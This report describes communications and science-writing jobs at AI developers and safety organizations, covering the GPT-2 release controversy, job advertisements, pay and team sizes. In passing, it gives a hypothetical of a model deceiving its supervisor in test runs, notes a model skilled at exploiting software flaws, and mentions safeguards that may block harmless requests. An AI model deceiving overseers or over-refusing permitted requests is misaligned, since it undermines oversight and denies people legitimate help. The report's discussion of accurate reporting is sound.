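# Communications and science-writing jobs at AI laboratories and AI safety organizations

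## What communications staff do and who employs them

Organizations that build, test or study advanced AI systems employ in-house communications staff to explain that work to outsiders. They write and edit accounts of technical findings, answer reporters' questions, run social media accounts, and draft speeches and articles for the organization's leaders. Their employers include companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and charities such as METR and FAR.AI.

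Journalism and campaigning require much the same skills as in-house communications. Journalists also explain AI research to the public, but they work for publications that are independent of the AI companies and can print what those companies would rather keep quiet. In-house communicators are paid by the organization they write about, which can stop a text from being published. Campaigners want to change a law or policy and choose their facts to serve that goal. Their work can overlap with in-house communications, since a developer that favours a bill may well ask its communications staff to help argue for it.

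### The employers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, get their money from customers and investors. They currently need a lot from investors because even massive revenue is not keeping pace with spending, according to Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest in history. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for much longer. What these developers publish about their research therefore reaches people who trade on it, as well as customers, regulators and potential recruits.

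Anthropic and OpenAI must also balance their shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, because both are public benefit corporations. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI completed its conversion to this legal form in October 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Communications staff at both companies therefore have to promote their products and warn about the technology's risks, often to the same readers.

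Anthropic's filing for its share sale devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One of the risks was that Anthropic's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The founders' letter in the same filing called Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

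Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, uses public money and answers to ministers. It has no product to sell or share price to consider, but it depends on developers for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to maintain a workable relationship with the companies it reports on.

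Research nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI run mainly on grants and donations. METR measures what AI systems can do on their own, and FAR.AI does technical research on AI safety. Their funders want evidence that the work reaches an audience, while other researchers need to find it sound, and the same text does not always satisfy both. A nonprofit that tests commercial models also needs the developers' cooperation.

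### The work and its products

Probably Good, a careers-advice organization, divides communications into public relations, marketing, outreach to people such as donors and decision-makers, internal communications, and work on behalf of one prominent individual. One person may do most of this in a small organization, while a large developer can have a whole department for it. When OpenAI appointed Hannah Wong as its first chief communications officer, she took charge of media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events, brand design, social media, and community and talent partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer*. She reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's researchers were then saying that they were close to AI with human-level "reasoning", and Axios noted that Wong's team would also have to explain what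 this meant.

The communications work closest to the science is producing research explainers, which are texts, videos or graphics that present a technical finding to people outside the specialty. Someone has to read the paper, ask the researchers what the result means, find an example that does not mislead, and decide which caveats have to stay, such as an artificial test setting or a small sample. The draft then needs sign-off before publication, for instance from researchers, lawyers or executives. Often the researchers write the first version and the communicator edits it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2, lists seven authors, followed by an editor, a designer, a cover artist and eleven people who commented on drafts.

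Media relations staff answer journalists' questions, offer them stories and prepare colleagues for interviews. Social media work is faster and more public. A communicator posts a short version of a finding, reads the responses and decides whether to reply. Writing for executives is less visible because the speech or article appears under the executive's name. It needs at least as much care, since readers take a chief executive's words as the company's position.

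One finding may go out in several forms, each for different readers.

| Form | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Methods, data and results in full | Researchers in the field |
| System card | A developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks, published with the model | Safety researchers, regulators, specialist reporters |
| Research explainer | One finding in plain language, often with graphics | Policy staff, scientists from other fields, interested members of the public |
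| Press release | An announcement with quotations, ready for reuse | Journalists |
| Embargoed briefing | An early look at a finding, on condition that nobody publishes before a set time (the embargo) | Selected journalists |
| Social media thread | The main point in a few short posts | Anyone, including many people who read nothing else |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, ran to 244 pages, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Very few people will read a document that long. Most people who hear about one learn of it through an explainer, a news story or a thread, and the writer of that shorter version has to choose what to leave out.

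### Accuracy and the employer's interest

A communicator owes readers an accurate account and owes the employer a favourable one, or at least one that fits what the employer has already said about itself. The account of itself and its work that an organization wants the public to accept is called institutional messaging.

The two duties often agree. An AI laboratory needs researchers, regulators and reporters to believe what it publishes, and a reporter who catches it claiming more than a study supports will trust its next announcement less. Credibility helps a company make money, and a safety institute depends on it almost entirely. But an overstatement gets attention the same day, while the damage usually comes late, if at all. Probably Good warns that most organizations, including nonprofits, have incentives to make misleading or even false claims to win over customers and donors or to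 manage their reputation. It advises communicators to be open about failures even when this has downsides.

The two duties conflict most obviously over bad news, such as a failed test or a model that did something embarrassing. They can also conflict over alarming claims about AI, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling people that it is powerful. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder on Claude Mythos Preview, said that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case. Outsiders have to judge such a claim by the evidence the company offers rather than by guessing at its motives. OpenAI ran into trouble over its evidence in 2019.

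### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced GPT-2, a program that had learned to predict the next word from 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening sentence, it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code, and the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI said it was concerned about malicious uses, including fake news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam.

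The OpenAI post included many caveats. GPT-2 repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. It produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and could do poorly on technical ones. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had picked the samples by hand. It called its decision to hold the model back an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

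Many of the headlines were simpler. The Independent's, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), attributed to the creators a phrase that their announcement does not contain. Wired ran a similar headline, and the Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. MIT Technology Review's more sober headline mentioned fake news, bogus tweets "and plenty of gibberish". Seven years later, The Decoder still opened its history of the episode by writing that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", with the phrase in quotation marks.

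The Next Web traced the difference between OpenAI's hedged post and the resulting coverage to the company's press operation. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, an ordinary practice that explains why so many stories appeared on the same day. About half of the email concerned GPT-2 and half concerned the ethics of releasing such models in general. Many reporters merged the two, which was easy to do with both in one email. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that their worry was about text generators as a class.

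Researchers in the field objected for different reasons. Some thought the work wasn't newsworthy. The machine-learning blog *Approximately Correct* called it good but ordinary, an advance that any of tens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, and asked what withholding it could achieve. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded the view among academics that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to generate media attention. Showing the large model to journalists first made this suspicion worse. The researcher Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that journalists had seen it while no researcher he knew of had.

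EFF, the digital-rights group, raised the objection most relevant to communications work. It pointed out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous assessment to support it, and that outsiders could not check the list without access to the model. EFF also criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw secret until someone has fixed it, then making it public. GPT-2 had no flaw that a vendor could patch, and OpenAI had set no date for full release.

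OpenAI had defenders too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued for withholding the full model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy circles reacted largely positively because they welcomed an attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if this model was not especially risky.

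The evidence does not establish that OpenAI set out to create a scare. OpenAI worded its announcement carefully and said openly that it wanted a debate. But it chose to give reporters a striking demonstration together with a general warning, and it gave other experts no way to test the warning. The public could come away with a false belief even if every sentence of the announcement was accurate. The main spokesman, policy director Jack Clark, had earlier been OpenAI's communications manager, so inexperience with the press does little to explain these choices.

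In May 2019 OpenAI began what it called a staged release of GPT-2. It published a model of about 350 million parameters that month, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied possible misuse. OpenAI reported in its six-month update that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. With the final release, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also published a model card, a short document on the model's known problems. This shows that the headlines were wrong about GPT-2, but not that the February warning was unreasonable, since the delay may have helped a little and the warning was partly about later systems.

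Most developers came to test a model before launch, add safeguards, publish a system card and then release it, rather than releasing it in stages. They often released it as an online service, so customers could use the model without having a copy. Keeping a model in-house was not always easy. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

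A lab again withheld a model from the public in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. This time, as The Decoder observed, the company had specific findings to show, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside programmers had also begun to report a sudden change in what AI tools could find. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public, and an accompanying version, Mythos 5, to vetted partners. Fable 5 passes most requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards, but conceded that they might block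 some harmless requests at first.

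## Job advertisements: duties, skills and pay

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Communications Manager, Safety* is among the most detailed that AI organizations have published for jobs of this kind. The manager will "define and reinforce OpenAI's POV" and must be able to explain the company's safety research without "creating unnecessary alarm". OpenAI's post about GPT-2 had led to alarming headlines in 2019, before the job was advertised.

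Advertisements are useful evidence because employers describe the duties and experience they want, and often print the salary. But they only show what employers say they want. An employer can ask for accuracy and then reward speed, or hire someone with half the listed experience. Anthropic says in its *Communications Manager, Research* advertisement that not all strong candidates will meet every qualification. Recruiters also know that reporters and rivals read job pages, so advertisements also serve as public messaging. Separate advertisements don't always represent separate jobs. OpenAI also published a *Research Communications Manager* advertisement with the same duties, experience and pay as the safety post, under a different title.

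### Two research posts compared

The OpenAI job is in San Francisco, with three days a week in the office. The manager works with researchers in alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do). For a major paper, the manager learns about the work from the researchers, picks the most important ideas and plans how to publish them, perhaps as a blog post, video or podcast. Editors, designers and policy staff help with the material. The manager also prepares researchers for interviews and maintains relationships with reporters who cover AI.

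OpenAI wants stories that avoid oversimplifying, overstating impact and alarming people unnecessarily. Overstating the impact of safety research makes OpenAI's models look better protected than they are, while needless alarm makes them look more dangerous. The advertisement doesn't explicitly warn against false reassurance, but it does ask the manager to help OpenAI communicate responsibly about limitations and uncertainty. The word "unnecessarily" also leaves a lot to judgment, since some findings are alarming even when described accurately.

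Suppose researchers run an artificial test on a model 100 times, and it deceives its supervisor in three of the runs. A careful explainer would give that count, describe the test and say whether anyone has seen the behaviour in ordinary use. "Our model deceives people" would overstate the result, while "Our model was honest in 97% of tests" would be true but would reassure many readers about a finding that worried the researchers.

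The manager must reinforce OpenAI's point of view on "key safety research topics" and how they connect to the company's research plans and mission. A single duty also requires the manager to make sure that launches are "grounded in evidence, appropriately scoped", and aligned with the company's safety, policy and communications priorities. The advertisement gives no rule for cases where the evidence and the priorities conflict. In practice, the outcome may depend on who has sign-off. The manager concentrates on planned stories and coordinates with separate teams that handle crises. An embarrassing finding could therefore be handled by different staff from those who usually explain the research.

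Anthropic wants a manager for much the same job, in New York, San Francisco or Seattle. The subjects include interpretability, alignment, the training of models, and model welfare, which is the question of whether an AI system could have experiences or interests that people should take into account. When Anthropic publishes a major paper, the manager is responsible for "owning the narrative", for the media strategy and for coordinating the other teams involved. In public relations, owning the narrative means settling what the story is about before other people tell a different one. The manager also finds speaking engagements, articles and interviews for research executives, to establish them as leading voices in AI safety.

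The listed duties do not mention accuracy by name. Anthropic comes closest when it asks for the judgment to handle new topics "with care" and for someone comfortable with "genuine uncertainty", where there may be no right answer yet. Model welfare is one such topic. Nobody can currently show whether a model has experiences, so a headline that settled the question either way would overstate what is known. The omission does not show that Anthropic cares less about accuracy than OpenAI does, since Anthropic's advertisements for editors mention it explicitly.

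OpenAI asks for a strong understanding of AI, safety research or a related field, while Anthropic treats familiarity with AI safety as an advantage rather than a basic qualification. Anthropic gives more weight to a record of successful campaigns and good relations with science reporters. OpenAI asks for at least seven years' experience and offers $185,000 to $205,000 plus equity. Anthropic asks for at least eight and offers $255,000.

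### Editors, speechwriters and policy communicators

Anthropic divides its other writing among several narrower posts. Its *Member of Editorial Staff* writes, commissions and edits essays, explainers and profiles for general readers, and must know the field well enough to spot "what's overclaimed", a skill few employers describe so directly. Anthropic wants someone who will "edit with conviction". The editor also looks after the company's voice and helps colleagues when a text needs to "sound like us".

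Anthropic's *Editorial, AI for Science* advertisement asks for new ways to explain complex ideas "without sacrificing accuracy" and a deep knowledge of what AI still cannot do for scientists. It also asks how Anthropic can differentiate itself from other developers on this subject. A writer could do both honestly, but a frank article about the limits of AI in biology, for example, will often describe limits that Anthropic's models share with other developers' models.

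The lead in Anthropic's *Strategy and Messaging Communications Lead, Narrative* post must "balance technical accuracy, emotional resonance, and strategic positioning". The lead's stories should encourage people to adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and strengthen the company's reputation. An editor who may not sacrifice accuracy has a stricter instruction than a lead who must balance it against other aims. It is hard to know how much this difference affects daily work, since the editor and the lead may well edit the same announcement.

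Anthropic's *Executive Communications Writer* writes speeches and helps leaders present the company's place at the research frontier, its "market-leading" commercial position and its commitment to public benefit. Anthropic also asks this writer for "epistemic humility", a readiness to accept that one may be wrong.

The Anthropic Institute, a new part of the company, brings together teams that test models for catastrophic risks, study how people use Claude and track AI's effects on jobs. Its stated mission includes reducing "information asymmetries", or telling outsiders more of what the company knows. Anthropic advertised for a communications lead to explain this research and build a "personal brand platform" for the institute's head, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's main spokesman on GPT-2 in 2019. A well-known head can draw attention to dry economic research, but a communicator with both duties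 might favour findings that suit Clark.

The Google DeepMind job closest to explaining research is the *Science & Frontier AI Research* writer, a London post with a deadline in February 2026. The writer attends research meetings, reads papers before publication and drafts the main texts for scientific launches. The writer must ensure "accuracy in technical claims across all materials" and fit the texts to the company's scientific "narrative and mission". The company's *Technical Writer, DeepMind* (2026) writes articles, speeches and talking points about AI and society, and must keep the messages consistent with the company's current focus.

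Reputation matters more in two other London posts, both at Google DeepMind. *Communications Lead, Post AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) covers what might follow artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The lead writes speeches, runs executives' social media accounts and helps to align messages with the company's "mission and business objectives". *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications*, a temporary parental leave cover post, is meant to build trust in the company among "key opinion formers" and advance its reputation and policy goals. The duty closest to ensuring accuracy is correcting misinformation quickly, which usually means correcting other people's mistakes.

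### Nonprofits and the UK institute

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization in San Francisco, assigns accuracy and reputation to different people. According to *Communications Lead (Research)*, the lead turns technical work into explainers and briefs, runs fact-checking and does the final quality control. The center's own page for the job, *Communications Lead (Research Translation)*, also lists making claims accurate and accessible among the main duties. *Head of Public Engagement / Communications* assigns "narrative architecture and reputation risk management" to the head of public engagement. The research lead reports to that head, so whether the arrangement protects accuracy depends on how they resolve disagreements when the lead objects to an appealing story.

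The Center for AI Safety also writes that public awareness is the biggest bottleneck in AI safety, and that it wants to "maximize the amount of attention" the subject receives. A false but exciting claim can attract plenty of attention without helping people understand the subject, which is presumably one reason the center wants someone to check the facts.

FAR.AI looked for a deputy to its head of communications and brand. Its *Senior Communications Manager* writes summaries of papers, manages embargoes and offers stories to the press. FAR.AI set a target of one to three high-quality media placements per quarter "with accurate framing". A target for press coverage can tempt people to promote weak findings, but this one is low enough to allow restraint, and an inaccurate story would not count towards it.

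Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wants its work to reach decision-makers as well as the public. In 2025 it renamed its "Communications Lead" job "Lead Editor" to stress knowledge of AI and hands-on writing and editing. The *Lead Editor* advertisement lists research editing as the most important duty, followed by social media, podcasts and the press. It mentions managing the organization's public image only as something to help with. Two later jobs divide some of this work. The *Communications Specialist* handles the newsletter, social media posts, advertising campaigns and the logistics of press inquiries, and the *Writer & Editor* joins a new team that produces journalism for a general audience.

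In January 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, advertised for someone to run its website and social media channels. The duties included producing "engaging and accurate content" with its research and policy staff, and monitoring online discussion of AI safety for chances to contribute. The institute did not mention reputation, but civil servants also have to consider ministers, which a job advertisement would not normally state.

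In 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that shows policymakers what could go wrong with AI, advertised for a *Research Communication Specialist*. The advertisement described a three-step outreach strategy. The first step was "flashy demos of scary AI capabilities" for the media, such as one of a kidnapper using AI to fake a mother's voice. The second was "rigorous scientific argument" for technology policy advisers, with the example of a cheap technique that defeats every known safety method. The third was economic analysis to support policy suggestions.

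A striking demonstration can be accurate, and Palisade planned to back up its demonstrations with arguments, but it intended the two for different audiences. Someone who saw the kidnapping story on the news would probably never read the material for policy advisers, and so might never learn how common or difficult such a crime was.

By late 2024 Palisade Research was looking for a content lead who could write "quickly, compellingly, and with high-integrity", and it described its demonstrations as rigorous. In a later advertisement, *Technical Journalist*, Palisade still asked for "stories that stick", but it brought the writer closer to the research. The writer would work with researchers throughout a project and help them sharpen their arguments and evidence.

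The table compares fourteen of the posts. Several of these advertisements survive as copies on job boards, and these copies can contain errors. The copy of Epoch AI's Lead Editor advertisement, which the table omits, gives the pay as $90,000 to $150,000 at the top and $80,000 to $110,000 further down.

| Employer | Post | Experience | Annual pay | Duties about accuracy | Duties about messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
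| OpenAI | Research Communications Manager, Safety | 7+ years | $185,000–$205,000 plus equity | Avoid oversimplifying, overstatement and needless alarm | Define and reinforce the company's point of view |
| Anthropic | Communications Manager, Research | 8+ years | $255,000 | None by name | Own the narrative at launches; raise executives' profiles |
| Anthropic | Member of Editorial Staff | No number; published or edited work | $295,000–$345,000 | Spot overclaiming; edit experts' drafts | Make texts sound like the company |
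| Anthropic | Communications Lead, The Anthropic Institute | 10+ years | $255,000–$320,000 | None by name | Build Jack Clark's personal brand; keep messages aligned |
| Anthropic | Executive Communications Writer | 8+ years | $295,000–$345,000 | None by name; asks for epistemic humility | Promote the company's research, business and public benefit |
| Anthropic | Editorial, AI for Science | No number; record of science or technical writing | $200,000–$255,000 | Explain without sacrificing accuracy | Set the company apart from other developers |
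| Google DeepMind | Science & Frontier AI Research writer | 5+ years | Not stated | Keep technical claims accurate | Fit the company's scientific narrative |
| Google DeepMind | Technical Writer | 10 years' writing; 5 years analyzing papers | Not stated | None by name | Keep messages consistent with company priorities |
| Google DeepMind | Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility | 8+ years | Not stated | Correct misinformation | Advance reputation and policy goals |
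| Center for AI Safety | Communications Lead (Research) | No number; science or technical communication | $110,000–$180,000 | Run fact-checks and final quality control | Maintain voice and tone; help prepare for interviews |
| FAR.AI | Senior Communications Manager | 5+ years | $125,000–$175,000 | Write accurate summaries; secure accurate coverage | Reflect the organization's values and voice |
| Epoch AI | Communications Specialist | 2+ years | $95,000–$140,000 | Write accurate short texts; flag pages that need correcting | Run advertising campaigns that leadership has approved |
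| Epoch AI | Writer & Editor | 5+ years as an editor | $150,000–$180,000 | Uphold editorial standards | Bring research to a wider audience |
| AI Safety Institute | Digital communications post | Some; no number | £37,150 plus pension | Keep the website accurate | Find opportunities to join the public conversation |

### The skills in practice

Google DeepMind expects its writer to digest model designs, test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Reading a paper critically requires looking past the summary to what the researchers measured, which models they tested and what they compared them with. If a model's score on a set of programming puzzles rises from 60% to 80%, for example, a writer can report that it got better at those puzzles, but the paper may have no evidence that it got better at a programmer's job.

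That reading helps with line editing, which means working through a draft sentence by sentence. Most of the work is shortening sentences, untangling them and replacing jargon, which is dull and harmless. But shortening "may help in some settings" to "helps" changes the claim, so an editor has to know which of a researcher's clumsy qualifications matter and which are just habit. Anthropic's editorial post also involves structural editing, such as moving the main finding closer to the start, and the editor is expected to keep the expert's own voice.

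Checking facts involves tracing numbers, names and quotations to their sources and confirming that the sources support the claims based on them, since a correct number can still appear in a misleading sentence. The Center for AI Safety makes one person responsible for the final check. At Epoch AI, the communications specialist checks links in the newsletter and flags web pages that need correcting, because text that was accurate when published can become wrong within months.

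Someone also has to decide whether a finding is news. FAR.AI asks its manager to "pitch responsibly", while Palisade Research wants a writer who knows which format "will make the biggest splash", which is a rather different instinct. A finding may be new and well supported but interest only a few specialists, in which case a technical blog post suits it better than a press release. That is probably hard to tell a researcher who has spent a year on the work. OpenAI might have had an easier time in 2019 if its communicators had presented GPT-2 as a finding for specialists.

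Nearly every employer wants people who can work with researchers. OpenAI's manager helps researchers anticipate questions, and Google DeepMind's technical writer needs five years' experience interviewing experts. The communicator has to ask basic questions without embarrassment, suggest a simpler explanation and let the researcher say what is wrong with it. Working with researchers from the start, as at Palisade, gives the writer more time to understand a project, but it probably also makes the writer fonder of the project and less likely to notice a weak result.

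Handling uncertainty means telling readers why a result is uncertain. If it rests on ten test runs, more runs could change it. If it comes from an artificial setting, more runs in that setting would not show what happens outside it. Experts may also disagree about what a result means even when nobody disputes the numbers, as they do over model welfare. The word "may" alone doesn't tell readers which of these reasons applies. Much of this skill is writing technique, though employers tend to describe it as a temperament, being "comfortable" with uncertainty.

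### Experience and technical knowledge

Very few of these posts suit beginners. Epoch AI's communications specialist post comes closest. It asks for two years of professional work, only some of which must be in communications, media or marketing. The organization invites applications regardless of credentials and offers room to move on to longer texts and editing, but the job involves a good deal of routine work, such as scheduling posts, arranging calls and chasing replies. The UK institute asked for previous experience in communications without setting a number of years, and some understanding of its research was desirable but not required. Palisade's content lead post could also accommodate different levels of seniority. None of these three is a trainee post for someone with no work experience.

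A job advertisement that states no minimum years of experience is not necessarily for a junior job. Anthropic's editorial post has no stated minimum, but applicants need published or edited work that proves they can do the job, and the pay suggests that Anthropic expects experienced people. The Center for AI Safety likewise wants a background in scientific or technical communication.

Google DeepMind has the strictest technical requirements. Its technical writer needs ten years of technical, economic or scientific writing or journalism focusing on AI, and five years in a role that involved analyzing peer-reviewed papers in AI or a related field. Probably few people have written about AI for that long. Palisade asks for a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and familiarity with AI and computer security. Anthropic's science editor needs deep knowledge of how researchers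 use AI, and an advanced scientific degree helps.

None of the posts in the table requires a computer science degree, however, and some employers would rather have an experienced editor than an AI specialist. For its writer and editor post, Epoch AI asks for at least five years' experience as an editor at a major publication, but adds that "Interest in learning matters more than expertise." Its lead editor had to be "deeply embedded" in current discussions about AI. The difference makes sense because the lead editor works directly on technical papers, while the writer and editor produces journalism for people who do not read them. FAR.AI treats familiarity with AI, technology or policy as a bonus, even though its manager helps to summarize research.

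Employers also test applicants instead of relying on their records. The UK institute set a writing task for people who passed the first interview, and FAR.AI uses a task and a work trial. Palisade pays applicants for a test and then for a trial of one or two weeks. Google DeepMind asks for a portfolio that shows the applicant can explain complex topics. A trial can show whether someone will misread a paper, which years of experience cannot. However, people without a job or children can more easily set aside a week or two for one.

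### Pay

Anthropic advertises the highest salaries here, from $200,000 for the science editor to $345,000 at the top of the range for both the general editor, who looks out for overclaiming, and the executive writer, who promotes the company. The manager who explains alignment research gets $255,000, the same as the strategist who works on the company's narrative. So these figures don't show that Anthropic pays more for messaging than for accuracy. Anthropic says its salaries come with equity, and OpenAI offers equity too, which gives communicators a personal stake in how investors see the company they write about.

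Salaries at the nonprofits in the table run from $95,000 to $180,000. The Center for AI Safety offered at most $180,000, in an advertisement dated February 2026 by a job board, for work that overlaps heavily with Anthropic's research post. A person moving from the Center to Anthropic would gain at least $75,000 a year before equity. Nonprofits must find it hard to keep experienced staff at those salaries, although some people will accept less money to work for an organization that doesn't sell a product.

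The UK institute offered a salary of £37,150, with a further £10,762 from the government towards a pension. At recent exchange rates, the salary is roughly half the lowest figure for Epoch AI's communications specialist. Much of the gap comes from differences in country and seniority. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, advertised for a senior external communications manager in late 2026 at £62,000 to £67,000.

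The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary in its technical posts, but its communications advertisement offered no such supplement. Non-technical staff must also meet the civil service's nationality requirements, so the institute recruits for communications from a smaller pool than for technical work, where it can hire people of almost any nationality.

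## Headcounts and surveys: how many of these jobs exist

Job advertisements cover only open posts, so most communications staff don't appear in them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given reporters rough totals for their teams. OpenAI had eight communications staff when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and more than 50 across the United States, Europe and Asia by August 2024, Axios reported. Anthropic had about 20 in May 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team*) and about 80 by November 2025 (Axios, *Scoop* on Sasha de Marigny's promotion to chief communications officer). Neither company appears to have given a newer total.

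### What the totals include

The Anthropic figures are not quite consistent. In May 2025 the team had about 20 people, and de Marigny planned to triple it by the end of the year, to about 60. In November Axios wrote that the team was tripling that year and totalled about 80, which is four times the May figure. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, repeated the total of 80 but spread the tripling over "several years", which fits the May figure no better.

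Rounding may explain part of the gap. Anthropic may also have changed whom it counted, although the May count of 20 already included brand, social media and editorial staff. The two headcounts are safer to use than the word "tripling".

OpenAI's totals have a similar problem. Hannah Wong's department also handled events and brand design, so some of its 50 people may have had jobs that OpenAI would not have called communications in 2022.

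Most of these people probably do not work on research. When OpenAI enlarged its team in March 2024, it hired one person to lead policy communications, one to run partnership communications and one to support both product and research communications, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). OpenAI has since added a lead for research, on its Platform & Research Communications team. But it has also advertised for communications managers for its advertising business (*OpenAI's Communications Manager, Monetization*), consumer campaigns (*OpenAI's Consumer Lifestyle Communications Manager*) and start-ups in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (*OpenAI's Start-up Communications Manager, EMEA*).

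Anthropic's vacancies give a rough idea of how its communications and editorial jobs compare in number with its marketing, events and brand design jobs. In April 2026 its *Join our team* page listed five communications and editorial posts and about 25 in marketing, events and brand design. The five were the research manager, the lead for the Anthropic Institute, and three posts covering the programming tool Claude Code, engineering articles and internal communications about policy. Vacancies are an imperfect guide to a team's make-up, since a company advertises where it is growing or where someone has just left.

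Anthropic has also advertised for a head of product communications to build a separate team that addresses business customers, developers and startups, and enthusiastic individual users. Hiring for that team would increase the company's communications headcount without adding anyone who explains research.

Some of Anthropic's growth did serve research. De Marigny told Axios she needed experts who could "spot an oversimplified explanation", and she invited biologists who love to communicate to get in touch. She wanted their work to satisfy biologists and still make sense to everyone else. She was also looking for journalists, designers, documentary makers and people who could turn data into graphics. Many of them could work on a research explainer one week and a product film the next, so even Anthropic might struggle to count its research communicators exactly.

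### Nonprofits and safety institutes

FAR.AI had a little over 20 staff in 2025 when it advertised for a head of communications to lead two specialists. It planned to spend over $1 million a year on the department. Filling the post would have given it three communicators, more than a tenth of its staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic would need more than 500 communicators to match that proportion.

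The comparison slightly overstates FAR.AI's emphasis on communications, because a small organization needs someone to run its website and answer reporters however few researchers it has. Its three communicators also had broader jobs. The head was to seek coverage in major newspapers, build relationships with policymakers, handle crises and oversee research summaries, any one of which could occupy an Anthropic employee full time.

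The Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI have each advertised enough posts to suggest a team of two or more. The UK AI Security Institute advertised one post in January 2025, but press officers elsewhere in its department may do some of its communications work.

Many organizations in the field are too small for a full-time communicator. A September 2025 census of AI safety organizations listed 70 that did technical work, and more than half of them had five people or fewer. In a group that small, the researchers probably write the blog posts and speak to reporters themselves. Two of the entries were individual researchers, Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, who do their own writing for the public and so create no communications jobs.

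### The 2025 census of AI safety workers

The census put the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) The same author had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Neither list had a separate category for communications.

The author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The final figure for each organization was partly a guess. Readers who worked in the field soon found problems with the figures.

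The most serious objection was that the census covered only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, so it missed many academics who do similar research under other names. It also left out several Chinese groups. An employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, while the census had 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than 30. The census listed 15 people at FAR.AI, which had 20-odd staff, not all of whom did technical research.

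The census also overcounted in places. It included the training and research group Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but an employee there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

Most of the objections suggest that the true total was higher than 1,100. One reader noticed that the new census had also raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the true 2025 total might be one and a half times the count, or even double. The author attributed the higher earlier figures partly to a change of method. The new census gave each organization its present size for every year since its founding, which overstates the field's past size. The figures are therefore better evidence of the field's size in 2025 than of how fast it grew.

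### An estimate of research-focused posts

None of these sources separates research communicators from other staff, so the estimate below is a new calculation. A research-focused post here means one whose holder spends at least half their time explaining research findings to outsiders. This definition excludes outside public relations firms, independent journalists, researchers who write their own articles, and the staff of TBPN, a technology talk show that OpenAI bought.

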